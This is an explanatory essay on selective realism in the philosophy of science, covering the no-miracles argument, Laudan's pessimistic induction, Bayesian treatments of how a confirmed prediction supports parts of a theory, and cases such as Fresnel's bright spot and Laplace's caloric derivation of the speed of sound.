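# Selective Realism: Which Parts of a Successful Theory or AI Answer Deserve Belief

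## Why success was thought to show truth, and why history made this doubtful

Selective realism is the view in the philosophy of science that a theory's correct predictions support only the claims they depended on. Philosophers developed it around 1990 to defend a broader trust in scientific theories against the fact that many theories had predicted well and later proved false. The question of how much to believe arises outside science too, whenever a source gets a checkable answer right and also makes many claims that nobody can check.

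In the 1810s, the French physicist Augustin Fresnel developed a theory that light consists of waves in the ether, an invisible medium filling all of space. The theory implied that a small round disc would cast a shadow with a bright spot in the middle. His colleague François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. Physicists no longer believe in the ether. But someone impressed by the spot in 1820 could have concluded that light travels as waves, that an ether carries them, that Fresnel's equations are right whatever light may be, or that the whole theory is true. Philosophers call a single claim of this kind a posit. Someone who checks an AI system's answer and finds it correct faces much the same choice about whether to believe the reasoning and side remarks that came with it.

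### The no-miracles argument

The more sweeping trust is called scientific realism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* defines it roughly as the view that well-confirmed theories are approximately true, that the entities they postulate exist, and that there is good reason to believe their main tenets. Fahrbach's *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science* gives as examples the atomic theory of matter, the theory of evolution and the role of viruses and bacteria in infectious disease. The dispute is mostly about unobservables, things such as electrons that nobody can perceive directly. Antirealists rely on theories to predict what instruments will register, but see no need to believe in the electrons.

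Realists argue from how well science works. The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart wrote in 1963 that if electrons exist, the behaviour of galvanometers and cloud chambers is just what one should expect, and that without electrons it would be a cosmic coincidence. Hilary Putnam gave the thought its best-known wording in 1975, when he called realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". Hence the name: the no-miracles argument. It is an inference to the best explanation, the kind of reasoning by which people conclude from scratching in the wall and missing cheese that they have a mouse. Step by step it goes roughly like this:

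1. Scientific theories are strikingly successful.
2. If they were approximately true, their success would be unsurprising.
3. If they were not, their success would be a miracle.
4. So they are probably approximately true.

Lyons, in *Scientific Realism* (2025), points to a shift between Smart's version of the argument and Putnam's. Smart used electrons to explain what instruments do. Putnam's version, the no-miracles argument proper, uses the truth of a theory to explain the theory's success. That makes it an argument about theories in general, so it can be tested against the history of theories.

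The antirealist Bas van Fraassen offered a rival explanation in 1980. Scientists discard theories that fail, so we should expect the remaining ones to succeed, just as we should expect surviving species to be fit to survive. Alan Musgrave, a realist, replied in 1985 that selection explains why accepted theories include successful ones, but not why a particular theory succeeds. It also does not explain how a theory that scientists selected for its past results could correctly predict an unexpected new one.

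Musgrave's second reply put novel prediction at the centre of the debate. A prediction has temporal novelty if nobody knew the result when the theorist made the prediction. It has use-novelty if the theorist did not use the result in building the theory, even if others already knew it. A theorist who adjusts a theory until it fits the known facts will get a fit whether or not the theory is true. Either kind of novelty rules out this explanation of a theory's success, so it cannot explain how Fresnel's theory predicted the bright spot.

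The argument is weakest in its use of the phrase "approximately true." Realists need the qualification because even the best current theories are unlikely to be exactly right. Lyons notes that general relativity and quantum field theory conflict, so at least one of them is at best close to the truth. Roughly, a theory is approximately true when the world is nearly as the theory describes it, but nobody has turned this idea into an accepted definition. One proposal in the spirit of Karl Popper counts a theory as approximately true if it has far more true consequences than false ones, but such a theory could still be wrong about every consequence tested so far. Closeness to the truth does not guarantee success either. Lyons imagines a copy of present-day physics in which the electron's charge is a billionth higher and everything else stays the same. The copy is very close to the original, but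 it predicts that all ordinary matter would repel all other matter.

### Laudan's list

In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, the American philosopher Larry Laudan (1981) left open what approximate truth is. He assumed only that a theory is not approximately true if its central terms refer to nothing, which he thought any realist would accept. For example, if nothing like genes existed, no genetic theory could be nearly right, however well it did in tests. He then listed a dozen theories that had been successful and well confirmed in their day, but whose central terms, as far as anyone can now tell, referred to nothing.

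The list includes the caloric theory, which treated heat as a fluid that passes from hot bodies to cold ones. It also includes the phlogiston theory, which held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston (chemists now think that they take up oxygen), and the humoral theory of medicine, which traced illness to an imbalance among four bodily fluids. The other nine are the crystalline spheres of ancient and medieval astronomy, the effluvial theory of static electricity, catastrophist geology with its universal flood, the vibratory theory of heat, the vital force theories of physiology, the optical ether, the electromagnetic ether, circular inertia and spontaneous generation.

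Laudan added that for every highly successful past theory whose terms refer, one could find "half a dozen" once successful theories whose terms do not. This six-to-one ratio has become famous, but he introduced it with "I daresay" and did not base it on a count. He also set a low bar for success, treating a theory as successful if it had worked in a variety of explanations, had led to some confirmed predictions and covered a good deal of ground.

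He also had cases of the opposite kind. Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents did badly for some thirty years before geologists adopted a much modified version, and eighteenth-century chemists mostly gave up on atoms because atomic theory was of so little use to them. Meanwhile, geologists who thought the continents stayed put had a successful science between about 1920 and 1960. Their theory referred to real things, since continents exist, but it was wrong about whether continents move.

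### An induction or a reductio

Philosophers call Laudan's argument the pessimistic induction. The name suggests a simple extrapolation, that today's successful theories are probably false because most successful theories of the past were. Putnam had raised a similar worry in 1978, that if no theoretical term used more than fifty years ago referred to anything, then perhaps no term used now does.

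The argument is not strong as an extrapolation. Laudan picked his examples because they suited his purpose, and they all come from before the twentieth century. *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by the realist Stathis Psillos, reviews several attempts at a better extrapolation. Moti Mizrahi collected 124 theories, drew 40 at random and found that scientists still accepted 72% of them, had abandoned 15% and were debating 12%. But scientists can accept a false theory, and an antirealist will point out that they once accepted caloric. Fahrbach argued that the amount of scientific work doubles every 15 to 20 years, so the discarded theories come from roughly the first 5% of it. Brad Wray replied that a scientist in 1950 could have made the same argument for the theories of 1890 to 1950, many of which did not last.

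Peter Lewis raised a subtler objection in 2001. Suppose that every true theory succeeds, that only 5% of false theories do, and that one theory in fifty is true. Out of 1,000 theories, 20 are true and successful, while 49 of the 980 false ones succeed by luck. The probability that a successful theory is true is then 20/69, or about 0.29:

P(true | successful) = (0.02 × 1) / (0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.29

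Success is an excellent sign of truth here, raising its probability from 2% to 29%, even though false successes outnumber true ones by more than two to one. On the same assumptions, a ratio of six to one would mean only that about one theory in 120 was true. So a long list of false successes does not by itself discredit the link between success and truth, since it may just reflect how rare true theories used to be. But this objection helps realists less than it seems to, because one still should not believe a theory that has a 29% chance of being true. To justify belief, a realist needs some reason to think that true theories are more common among today's candidates than they were among past ones.

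Psillos (1996), in *Scientific Realism and the 'Pessimistic Induction'*, took the target to be the explanatory connection between truth and success. He reconstructed the argument as a kind of reductio, which starts from the realist's own belief and ends by removing the grounds for it:

- **(A)** Currently successful theories are truthlike, that is, approximately true.
- **(B)** If currently successful theories are truthlike, then past theories are not.
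- **(C)** These past theories were successful all the same.

Laudan can grant (A) for the sake of argument. (B) rests on the conflict between old and new theories. For example, if present-day physics is right that there is no ether, then theories built around the ether were wrong. (C) lists past theories that were successful. Together, these claims imply that some theories succeeded without being approximately true, so success cannot entitle anyone to believe (A). Current theories may all be true, but the realist has lost the main reason for saying so. The argument does not depend on what proportion of successful theories were false, or on whether the sample was random.

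Laudan's 1981 wording fits this reading better. He wrote that his cases should give realists pause about inferring approximate truth from success, and he made no forecast about the fate of current science. In *Scientific Realism* (2016), Lyons also reads the 1981 paper as a deductive argument, though he notes that Laudan endorsed the plain induction in works of 1977 and 1983. The reductio is harder to answer than the induction, whichever Laudan intended.

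If realists claim that success always goes with truth, one counterexample is enough to refute them, and it need not be historical. Mizrahi replies on their behalf that they make a weaker claim, that success can indicate truth with some exceptions, just as flying is characteristic of birds even though kiwis do not fly. A list of successful but false theories is then useful, because the number and quality of the exceptions matter. Lyons has a different reason to keep collecting such theories. Realists said that only truth could explain striking success, and each false theory that achieved it adds a success that truth does not explain.

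### Harder lists and the selective reply

Premise (C) was easier for realists to attack, because Laudan had required so little of a successful theory. Musgrave remarked in 1985 that few, and arguably none, of Laudan's theories had any novel predictive success. A physician can explain any illness after the fact by some imbalance of the humours, and doing so would be no miracle if humours did not exist. If success requires novel predictions, most of the dozen are no longer counterexamples. According to Vickers's *A Confrontation of Convergent Realism* (2013), the ones that philosophers still argue about are phlogiston, caloric and the optical ether.

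The relief did not last, because in 2002 Lyons published a list of thirteen false theories that had passed the stricter test. It included Newtonian mechanics, Dalton's atomic theory, August Kekulé's theory of the benzene molecule and Niels Bohr's theory of the atom. Vickers assembled a list of twenty cases, which included seven of Lyons's and left out six that he thought less significant. Some of the twenty are in the table.

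| Theory | What its supporters believed | What they got right |
|---|---|---|
| Caloric | Heat is a fluid | The speed of sound in air |
| Phlogiston | Burning things give off phlogiston | Heating a calx (a metal oxide) in hydrogen turns it into metal |
| Kepler's *anima motrix* | A force streaming from the sun pushes the planets along | The sun rotates, in the same direction as the planets orbit |
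| Teleomechanism | A goal-directed vital force steers the growth of embryos | Gill slits appear in the course of human development |
| Dirac's hole theory | The vacuum is an infinite sea of particles | The positron exists |
| Sommerfeld's atom | Relativity affects the paths that electrons follow round the nucleus | The fine structure of hydrogen's spectral lines |

Some of these cases are more troublesome than others. Physicists had measured the speed of sound long before anyone derived it using caloric, so the derivation was only use-novel. Paul Dirac's prediction of the positron was novel in the strict sense, because experimenters found the particle a year later, in 1932.

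A novel prediction's success is not enough to justify belief in the theory behind it. Immanuel Velikovsky argued in 1950, largely from myths and ancient manuscripts, that Venus had come out of Jupiter as a comet and nearly hit the Earth, and he concluded that its surface must still be hot. Venus is hot, though most scientists at the time expected otherwise. But "hot" covers an enormous range of temperatures, and Vickers thinks that such a vague success gives no reason to believe any of the story. Precision is not enough either. A rule that Johann Titius published in 1766 gives the planets' distances from the sun as 4 + 3 × 2ⁿ, on a scale where the Earth is at 10. It put the next planet beyond Saturn at 196, and Uranus, which William Herschel discovered in 1781, is within about 2% of that distance. But the rule's next step puts Neptune almost 30% too far out. Vickers therefore thinks predictions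 are impressive to different degrees, depending on how easily they could have come true by luck and how closely the measurements match them. Belief in the theory should then come in degrees too. Sommerfeld's result does very well by both measures, so a stricter standard would not exclude it.

The selective reply challenges the remaining premise, (B), which treats a past theory as a single thing that is either truthlike or not. A theory contains many posits, and the derivation of a given prediction, the chain of premises and inferences leading to it, may use only some of them. If the posits used were approximately true and have a place in today's theories, then the old theory's success was not a miracle, and the falsity of the rest does not weaken the link between success and truth. Philip Kitcher in 1993 and Psillos a little later developed this reply independently, each with his own way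 of identifying the posits that contributed to a theory's success. It is now known as *divide et impera*, divide and rule. Henri Poincaré and Pierre Duhem anticipated it in the 1900s, when they argued that the mathematical relations in a theory survive when physicists abandon its picture of the hidden causes.

Laudan anticipated this move and thought it would require realists to give up too much. They had always insisted that evidence for a theory supports all of it, including its deepest claims about what there is. Once they concede that a test supports only part of a theory, those deep claims may be exactly what it doesn't support. The warning is fair, so a selective realist has to say which parts the evidence supports and show that some of them go beyond what people can observe. There are two main candidates. Kitcher and Psillos think that particular claims survive, including claims about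 unobservable things and what they do. John Worrall, who revived Poincaré's idea in 1989, thinks that structure survives, meaning the relations that the equations express, without any account of the things that stand in those relations.

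## How one confirmed prediction spreads support over several claims

Both proposals assume that a successful prediction can support one part of a theory without supporting the rest. Pierre Duhem, who anticipated the selective reply, also gave the best-known reason to doubt this. He pointed out that a physicist can derive an observable prediction from a hypothesis only by combining it with other theories and with assumptions about the instruments, so an experiment tests the whole group together. Philosophers call this view confirmation holism.

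Duhem's example was Léon Foucault's experiment on the speed of light. Newton and his followers thought that light was a stream of particles, and their theory implied that it travels faster in water than in air. Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Arago concluded that light is not made of particles. Duhem argued that the result showed an error somewhere in Newton's assumptions, including those about how water acts on the particles, and that physicists could have built a particle theory to fit the result if they had wanted to.

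The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes two cases in which astronomers had to decide where such an error lay. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, they kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it didn't exist, and the error was in Newton's theory.

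In 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the idea from physics to all knowledge, writing that "the unit of empirical significance is the whole of science". In *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, Gillies argues that the two men held importantly different views, though people often speak of a single Duhem-Quine thesis. The difference that matters for selective realism is the size of the group. Duhem's group contains the claims a physicist used to derive the prediction, while Quine's contains everything anyone believes. If a success supported all of Quine's group as a block, the bright spot would support the ether as much as the waves, and selective realism would have no basis for believing one over the other. Duhem's version allows that posits outside the derivation gain no support, but it does not settle how to divide the support among the posits inside it.

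### The problem of irrelevant conjunction

The simplest account of how predictions support theories is hypothetico-deductive confirmation. In the version that Sprenger (2011), in *Hypothetico-Deductive Confirmation*, sets out, evidence E confirms a hypothesis H, given background assumptions K, when:

- H and K are consistent with each other;
- H and K together entail E;
- K alone does not entail E.

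For example, let H be the hypothesis that light behaves like a wave. K is the claim that a beam passes through two slits onto a screen, and that waves passing through two slits interfere. H and K together entail a pattern of light and dark bands. The bands appear, so they confirm H.

A valid deduction stays valid when a premise is added, so if H and K entail E, then H, K and any further claim X also entail E. E therefore also confirms "H and X" for any X consistent with H and K. In Sprenger's example, the bands confirm "Light is an electromagnetic wave and Earth is a disc". Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction.

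The problem grows if we add the natural principle that evidence for a claim is also evidence for whatever the claim entails. The bands would then confirm that the Earth is a disc, and by the same reasoning almost any observation would confirm almost anything. Theo Kuipers, a Dutch philosopher of science, avoids this by rejecting the principle. He accepts that E confirms "H and X" but not that it confirms X alone, so the support can be located in H. This gives selective realists the result they want, but it also excludes support that a good rule should allow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation notes that on the hypothetico-deductive account even a million white swans do not confirm that the next swan will be white, because a claim about the next swan entails nothing about the others.

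### Dividing the credit with probabilities

Bayesians can separate these cases because they treat belief as a matter of probability. On their account E confirms a claim if it makes the claim more probable than before. Suppose that H has a probability of 0.2 and X a probability of 0.3, and that neither has any bearing on the other. H entails E, and if H is false, E has a probability of 0.1 whether or not X is true. There are four possibilities:

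| Possibility | Probability before E | Chance of E | Probability after E |
|---|---|---|---|
| H and X | 0.06 | 1 | 0.21 |
| H without X | 0.14 | 1 | 0.50 |
| X without H | 0.24 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Neither | 0.56 | 0.1 | 0.20 |

Multiplying the second column by the third and adding the products gives the probability of E, which is 0.28. Dividing each product by 0.28 gives the last column. The probability of H has risen from 0.2 to 0.71, and that of "H and X" from 0.06 to 0.21. But the probability of X, which is the sum of the first and third rows in the last column, is still 0.30, so the evidence made the conjunction more probable only by making H more probable.

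This is an argument against believing whole theories because they succeed. "H and X" can never be more probable than X, so it will stay below 0.30 even if H makes a hundred more correct predictions, as long as none of them bears on X. If a theory has ten idle posits, each independent of the others and with a probability of 0.5, the probability of the whole theory stays below one in a thousand however well it predicts. Believing all of it requires other evidence for the idle posits.

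Bayesians have argued more about the conjunction than about X. Hawthorne and Fitelson (2004), in *Re-solving Irrelevant Conjunction with Probabilistic Independence*, proved that when X adds nothing to what H says about E, "H and X" gains less than H does. If one measures the gain by subtraction, the rule is:

gain of (H and X) = P(X | H) × gain of H

In the example, "H and X" gains 0.3 × 0.51, or about 0.15, by subtraction. But if we divide the new probability by the old, H and "H and X" gain equally, since both grow about 3.6 times. Crupi and Tentori (2010) found a more awkward problem with evidence that counts against H. If E fails to occur, H drops from 0.2 to zero and "H and X" drops only from 0.06 to zero, so by subtraction the hypothesis with the irrelevant addition loses less. A selective realist can mostly stay out of this dispute, because X itself gains nothing on any of the measures.

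Now suppose that the derivation needs two premises, A and B. Each has a probability of 0.5, independently of the other. E is certain if both are true and otherwise has a probability of 0.1. The overall probability of E is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 0.325, and after E the probability of A is

P(A | E) = (0.25 + 0.25 × 0.1) / 0.325 ≈ 0.85

The same goes for B. So a confirmed prediction can support each of the claims tested together, but not a claim that was present without being used to make the prediction.

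The claims need not gain equally, either. If A starts at 0.9 and B at 0.2, with everything else the same, a successful prediction raises A to 0.96 and B to 0.69. A failed one lowers A only to 0.88 but B to 0.02. In 1979 Jon Dorling developed this kind of answer to Duhem's question about which claim to blame when a prediction fails. It makes sense of the astronomers' response to Uranus, since they had much better reason to trust Newton's theory than to think they had found every planet. Sprenger objects to such calculations because scientists may start from very different probabilities, and the theory behind the calculations gives no ground for calling even extreme ones irrational. Holism is still right that logic alone does not divide the credit, because the division also depends on how plausible each claim was beforehand.

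Premises that gain support together can also lose it together. In the earlier example, E raised the probabilities of A and B from 0.5 to 0.85 each. If physicists then discover that B is false, the probability of A falls back to 0.5, because with B false, E had a probability of 0.1 whether or not A was true. Similarly, if the derivation of the bright spot had really needed the ether, the spot would have stopped supporting the other premises once physicists gave up the ether. So a selective realist has to show not only that some premises of an old derivation have survived, but also that the derivation could do without the false ones or needed only some true part of them.

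Evidence can also confirm two hypotheses separately without confirming them jointly, as *A New Condition for Agglomeration in Bayesian Confirmation* (Koscholke, 2024) discusses. For instance, when antibiotics fail to cure an infection, a doctor has more reason to suspect that one virus is the sole cause, and more reason to suspect that another is, but no more reason to think that both are, since they can't both be.

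### How surprising the prediction was

The amount of credit depends heavily on how likely E would have been if H were false. Take a hypothesis with a prior probability, meaning its probability before the evidence, of 0.05. If it entails something that had a 0.5 chance of happening anyway, the success raises it to about 0.10. If the chance was 0.001, the success raises it to about 0.98:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.10

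0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.98

The same arithmetic applies to Velikovsky's correct prediction that Venus is hot. A realist cannot dismiss this case by calling Velikovsky's posits idle, because he used them to reach the prediction. He argued that Venus had repeatedly passed close to the sun, that its violent encounters had turned motion into heat, and that these events were too recent for the planet to have cooled.

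The vagueness that Vickers blames is only part of the explanation. Any temperature above about 50°C would have counted as hot, but scientists had expected a cold surface because the clouds reflect so much sunlight, so even this vague prediction was somewhat surprising. Suppose a hot surface had a probability of 0.2 if Velikovsky was wrong. Finding one would then have raised a hypothesis with a starting probability of 0.05 to 0.21, which is not negligible. But a hypothesis that started at one in 10,000 would have reached only about one in 2,000. Velikovsky's story conflicted with so much of what astronomers knew about planets that its low starting probability is at least as important as the vagueness in keeping it incredible.

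In 2009 Kyle Stanford, an American critic of realism, raised what he called the threshold problem. If some novel successes are too weak to justify belief, realists must explain how strong a success has to be before we should conclude that the theory must be true, and Stanford thinks they have no principled way to set that threshold. Vickers replies that we can tell Velikovsky falls short without knowing where the threshold is. He also holds that belief comes in degrees, in which case there is no threshold to set. On his view, a realist is someone who thinks that at least some successes justify high confidence in the posits that produced them, even if most do not.

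The arithmetic supports Vickers's view, because the probability of H rises from 0.10 to 0.98 without any natural break as E becomes less likely on other grounds. But his reply does not remove the disagreement, since someone who gave the hypothesis a prior of one in 100,000 would end up at about 1% after the same confirmed prediction. Realists and antirealists often disagree about such priors, and Vickers grants that matching degrees of confidence to degrees of success remains a problem.

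The figure of 0.001 also has to cover every way E could have come about if H is false, including through rival theories nobody has thought of. This is manageable in a well-run medical trial, because the experimenters have ruled out most other explanations by design. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation points out that it is much less clear how to do this for deep theories, where nobody has an orderly list of the alternatives. A realist who says that a theory's success would be a miracle unless the theory were true is claiming that this probability is tiny, and needs an argument for that claim.

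Evidence that is already known poses a further problem, because if E is certain, it cannot raise the probability of anything. But the slow drift in Mercury's orbit strongly supported Einstein's general relativity, even though astronomers had known about the drift for decades. Some Bayesians respond by asking how probable E would have been if it weren't already known. Others say the new evidence was the discovery that relativity entailed the drift without any special adjustment. Critics reply that the drift itself also supports the theory. The problem affects every success that is merely use-novel, including the caloric theory's derivation of the speed of sound.

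### Attempts to define support for a part

These calculations assume that someone has already divided the theory into H and X. Several philosophers have tried to say in general when evidence supports a particular part of a theory.

In 1980 Clark Glymour proposed that scientists test one part of a theory by using other parts to interpret the data, a method he called bootstrapping. For example, testing Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration requires a value for the force, which cannot be observed directly. Scientists can use the law of springs to calculate the force from how far a spring has stretched, then check whether it equals the measured mass times the measured acceleration. Only posits used in the calculation can gain support from the test. That support is always relative to the other laws used, so the test does not settle whether to believe all the laws together. Several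 critics argued that bootstrapping faced much the same difficulties as the hypothetico-deductive account it was meant to replace.

Glymour thought the older account was hopeless, and one of his reasons bears on idle posits. Since the bright spot appeared, it is true that if the ether exists, the spot appears. If we add this conditional to the background assumptions, the posit that the ether exists helps to entail the spot. Sprenger answers that this counts the evidence twice, because the spot is the only reason to accept the conditional. His answer deals with this case, but there are subtler ones. Defenders of the particle theory of light kept reworking their other assumptions until they could recover results that wave theorists had already derived. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation, it was quite clear at the time that they were repairing weaknesses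 rather than achieving successes. So a posit does not deserve credit just because someone can write down a derivation that uses it.

Ken Gemes tried to define what counts as part of a claim. "Light is a wave" entails "Light is a wave or the Earth is a disc", but the second claim does not seem to be part of the first one's content. Gemes explains that the second claim could be true because the Earth is a disc, even if light is not a wave. On his definition, a content part of a claim is a consequence that cannot come true in a way that the claim rules out. He then proposed, in 1993, breaking a theory up into natural axioms and crediting an axiom only if every set of axioms that yields the evidence contains it as a part. This is very close to the idea of a working posit.

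Sprenger explains that the word "natural" is the weak point, because it is not clear which ways of breaking up a theory should count. Gerhard Schurz avoided the need for axioms by calling a premise irrelevant if its terms could be swapped for arbitrary others without making the deduction invalid. But his test can give different results for two wordings of the same claim, and the repairs made it much more complicated. Sprenger proposes that a success supports a theory as a whole only if the theory can be divided into content parts, each of which a failed prediction would have put at risk. The claims realists most want to defend are about unobservable things, and Sprenger admits that such claims pass these tests only with the help of strong assumptions connecting them to what we can observe.

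None of these definitions gives an amount of support. Hawthorne and Fitelson's result does, but only for the conjunction "H and X", and it doesn't settle what happens to X. Their paper shows why this question is harder than the table suggests. Fitelson's *Putting the Irrelevance Back Into the Problem of Irrelevant Conjunction* (2002) had treated X as irrelevant only if it was independent of H, of E and of the two together. The later paper requires only that X make no difference to the probability of E once H is given, so X can be irrelevant to the derivation and still be closely connected with H.

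### When an unused claim gains

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be two-headed or fair. Let H be the claim that it has two heads, E that the first toss lands heads, and X that the second toss lands heads. E follows from H without X. But when the first toss lands heads, the probability of H rises from 0.50 to 0.67, and this raises the probability of X from 0.75 to 0.83. Similarly, seeing a white swan can raise the probability that the next swan will be white.

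X need not follow from H for this to work. If X makes no further difference to E once we know whether H is true, then

P(X | E) − P(X) = [P(X | H) − P(X | not-H)] × [P(H | E) − P(H)]

The change in X's probability is the change in H's probability multiplied by the difference between X's probability if H is true and its probability if H is false. In the table that difference was zero, so X stayed at 0.30. If X is less likely when H is true, a successful prediction that raises H's probability lowers X's.

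This gives selective realists a problem with their favourite example. Even if they are right that the derivation of the bright spot did not use the ether, a physicist in 1820 would still have thought that waves need something to travel through. Suppose this physicist gave the wave theory a probability of 0.2, and gave the ether a probability of 0.9 if light was a wave and 0.15 if it was not, or 0.30 overall. If the spot raised the probability of the wave theory to 0.71, it also raised the probability of the ether from 0.30 to 0.69. The physicist calculated correctly, but started from the mistaken belief that light waves need a medium, which the experiment did not test.

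So an idle posit can gain support from a success if there is good reason to think that it is more likely to be true if a working posit is true, or that both come from a source that the success shows to be reliable. To deny the ether any support, a selective realist has to show both that the derivation did not use it and that the wave theory gave no good reason to believe in it.

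## Finding the claims a success depended on

To decide whether a derivation used a posit, we have to know what the derivation was. Scientists rarely write down everything that led them to a prediction, and some of what led them there may not belong in the derivation.

Vickers illustrates this with the achromatic lens. A simple glass lens bends blue light more than red, so it focuses the colours at different distances, and early telescopes gave everything coloured fringes. People don't see such fringes with their own eyes, and eighteenth-century lens makers supposed this was because the eye's lens and the fluids around it cancelled each other's spread of colours. This suggested combining two kinds of glass. By the 1750s Chester Moor Hall and John Dollond had each built a double lens of crown glass and flint glass that removed the fringes. But they were wrong about the eye, which has the same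 defect as a simple lens and relies on the brain to remove the fringes.

It looks as if a false belief about the eye produced a better telescope. Vickers thinks that the belief was outside the derivation. It gave the lens makers the idea of a double lens, but they had to get the design from the way light behaves in glass. In modern terms, the power of a lens measures how strongly it bends light, and a lens spreads the colours by a fixed fraction of its power, about 1/60 for crown glass and 1/36 for flint. A concave lens has negative power and spreads the colours the opposite way. If the convex crown lens has a power of 2.5 and the concave flint lens a power of −1.5, then

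total power = 2.5 − 1.5 = 1

total spread of colours = 2.5/60 − 1.5/36 = 0

The pair still focuses light, but without the fringes. This calculation uses no facts about the eye, and a lens maker who had copied the eye closely would have copied its fringes too.

The verdict changes if we describe the success as the prediction that some double lens would remove the fringes. The derivation then uses the false belief about the eye directly, since if two materials can remove the fringes there, some pair of materials can remove them. Vickers replies that such a vague prediction earns little credit, because any one of a great many lenses would have made it come true. This may underrate the prediction, because Newton had concluded that no combination of lenses could remove the colours and still bend the light, and anyone who trusted him would have found even the vague prediction surprising. Its success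 would then have been some reason to believe the story about the eye, though not a strong one.

Vickers admits it is not always clear where a derivation begins and ends. Adding an unstated assumption, for example that glass can do whatever the fluids in the eye can do, can bring a belief that seems to be outside the derivation into it. Historians also reconstruct the same episode in different ways. *Pluralism in Historiography* mentions rival accounts even of a single laboratory procedure, Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge with drops of oil. So realists and their critics may each find a reconstruction that suits them.

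### Kitcher's working posits

Kitcher's distinction applies to posits that more clearly belong to the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his working posits as those that occur in the theory's patterns of explanation, and his presuppositional posits as things that apparently have to exist for those explanations to be true.

The ether is Kitcher's example of a presuppositional posit. Every point on the edge of a round disc is equally far from the centre of its shadow, so waves that pass the edge arrive there in step and reinforce each other, producing a bright spot. The calculation needs the wavelength, the distances and a rule for adding waves together, but not what is waving. Fresnel thought that something had to be waving. Egg's *What Is Kitcher's Real Realist Really a Realist about?* quotes Kitcher, commenting on Egg's own proposal, as saying that Fresnel "could actually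 have delivered his explanations and predictions without that assumption".

In 2001, Kitcher replaced the term "presuppositional posits" with "idle wheels". The new term is simpler, but it hides the difference between assumptions a scientist didn't need and assumptions he didn't use, since he may have used some he didn't need. For the bright spot, Fresnel seems neither to have needed the ether nor to have used it, so the ether is an easy case.

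Egg thinks that Kitcher also needs to explain what a posit must contribute to a theory's success. He compares the ether with the neutrino, a particle that Wolfgang Pauli proposed in 1930 because some energy seemed to vanish in beta decay, a kind of radioactivity. Enrico Fermi built a successful theory of beta decay on Pauli's idea. According to Egg, physicists around 1950 believed in the neutrino for much the same reason that earlier physicists had believed in the ether, which was that it seemed essential to a successful theory. Nobody had direct evidence of either one. In the mid-1950s, Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan detected the effects of neutrinos hitting protons. They looked for a double signal and checked whether anything else could have caused either half of it.

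Egg would therefore believe only in posits that cause something that would not otherwise have happened. This test supports belief in the neutrino but not the ether. However, many successful predictions come from symmetries and other regularities that do not involve any particular cause, and Egg would not believe in the posits behind them. He also recognises the worry that, even about the neutrino, his realist can say only that something has the effects attributed to it, not what that thing is.

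### Psillos's test

In 1999 Psillos proposed a more exact test, which Lyons (2006), in *Scientific Realism and the Stratagema de Divide et Impera*, quotes in full and criticises. Suppose that scientists derive a prediction P from a hypothesis H, some other hypotheses H′ and some auxiliary assumptions A. H contributed indispensably to the prediction if:

- H, H′ and A together lead to P;
- H′ and A do not lead to P without H;
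- no other available hypothesis H*, consistent with H′ and A, can replace H in the derivation without loss.

The requirement that H′ and A not be enough on their own excludes posits that the derivation doesn't need. For example, if we remove the claim that the Earth is a disc from the derivation of the light and dark bands, the bands still follow. But someone could combine two claims into a single hypothesis, "Light is a wave and the Earth is a disc." The bands don't follow without that hypothesis, so the claim about the disc would get credit for predicting them. The replacement clause prevents this, because "Light is a wave" can replace the longer hypothesis.

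Psillos also had to restrict what could count as a replacement. Otherwise one could always replace H with a hypothesis that has the prediction written into it, and no posit would be indispensable. He therefore requires H* to have some independent motivation, to be potentially explanatory, and not to be ad hoc. To avoid being ad hoc, H* must, among other things, not use the data that P predicts.

### Caloric and the speed of sound

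The caloric theory's derivation of the speed of sound is a good case to try the test on. A sound wave squeezes the air as it passes, and the more strongly air resists squeezing, the faster the wave travels. Newton derived the formula

speed = √(pressure / density)

on the assumption that the air stays at the same temperature. The result was much too low. The third edition of his *Principia* gives 979 feet per second, but also a figure of 1,142, which matched the measurements better. To get the higher figure he made what Acoustics Today (2009) calls an "imaginative and specious correction" for the size of the particles of air.

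Laplace gave a better explanation in *On the Speed of Sound in Air and Water*, which he read to the French Academy of Sciences in December 1816. Air warms when compressed, and a sound wave compresses it too quickly for the heat to escape. The warmer air pushes back harder. Laplace concluded that the correct speed was Newton's multiplied by √γ, where γ (gamma) is the heat needed to warm air by one degree when it is free to expand, divided by the heat needed when its volume is fixed. Physicists now call this the adiabatic correction. Laplace put γ at 1.5.

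| Source of the figure | Speed of sound at six degrees, in metres per second |
|---|---|
| Newton's formula | 282.42 |
| Newton's formula × √1.5 | 345.89 |
| The Academy's measurement of 1738 | 337.18 |

Newton's formula falls short by 16%, while the corrected speed is only 2.6% too high. (Laplace's paper has 345.45, apparently a slip in the arithmetic.)

Laplace explained the warming with caloric. He thought that when heated air expands, some of the caloric it absorbs becomes latent and stops affecting the temperature, and that compressing the air releases it again. If H is this claim about latent caloric, it passes the first two parts of Psillos's test, because Laplace gets a speed of sound of about 346 metres per second with it and 282 without it. But latent caloric was not indispensable. It could be replaced by the claim that rapid compression warms air, which physicists knew from experiments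 unrelated to sound and which leads to the same correction. The nineteenth-century historian of science William Whewell described Laplace's correction without mentioning caloric. The replacement is still part of physics, which now explains the warming by the work done in compressing the air.

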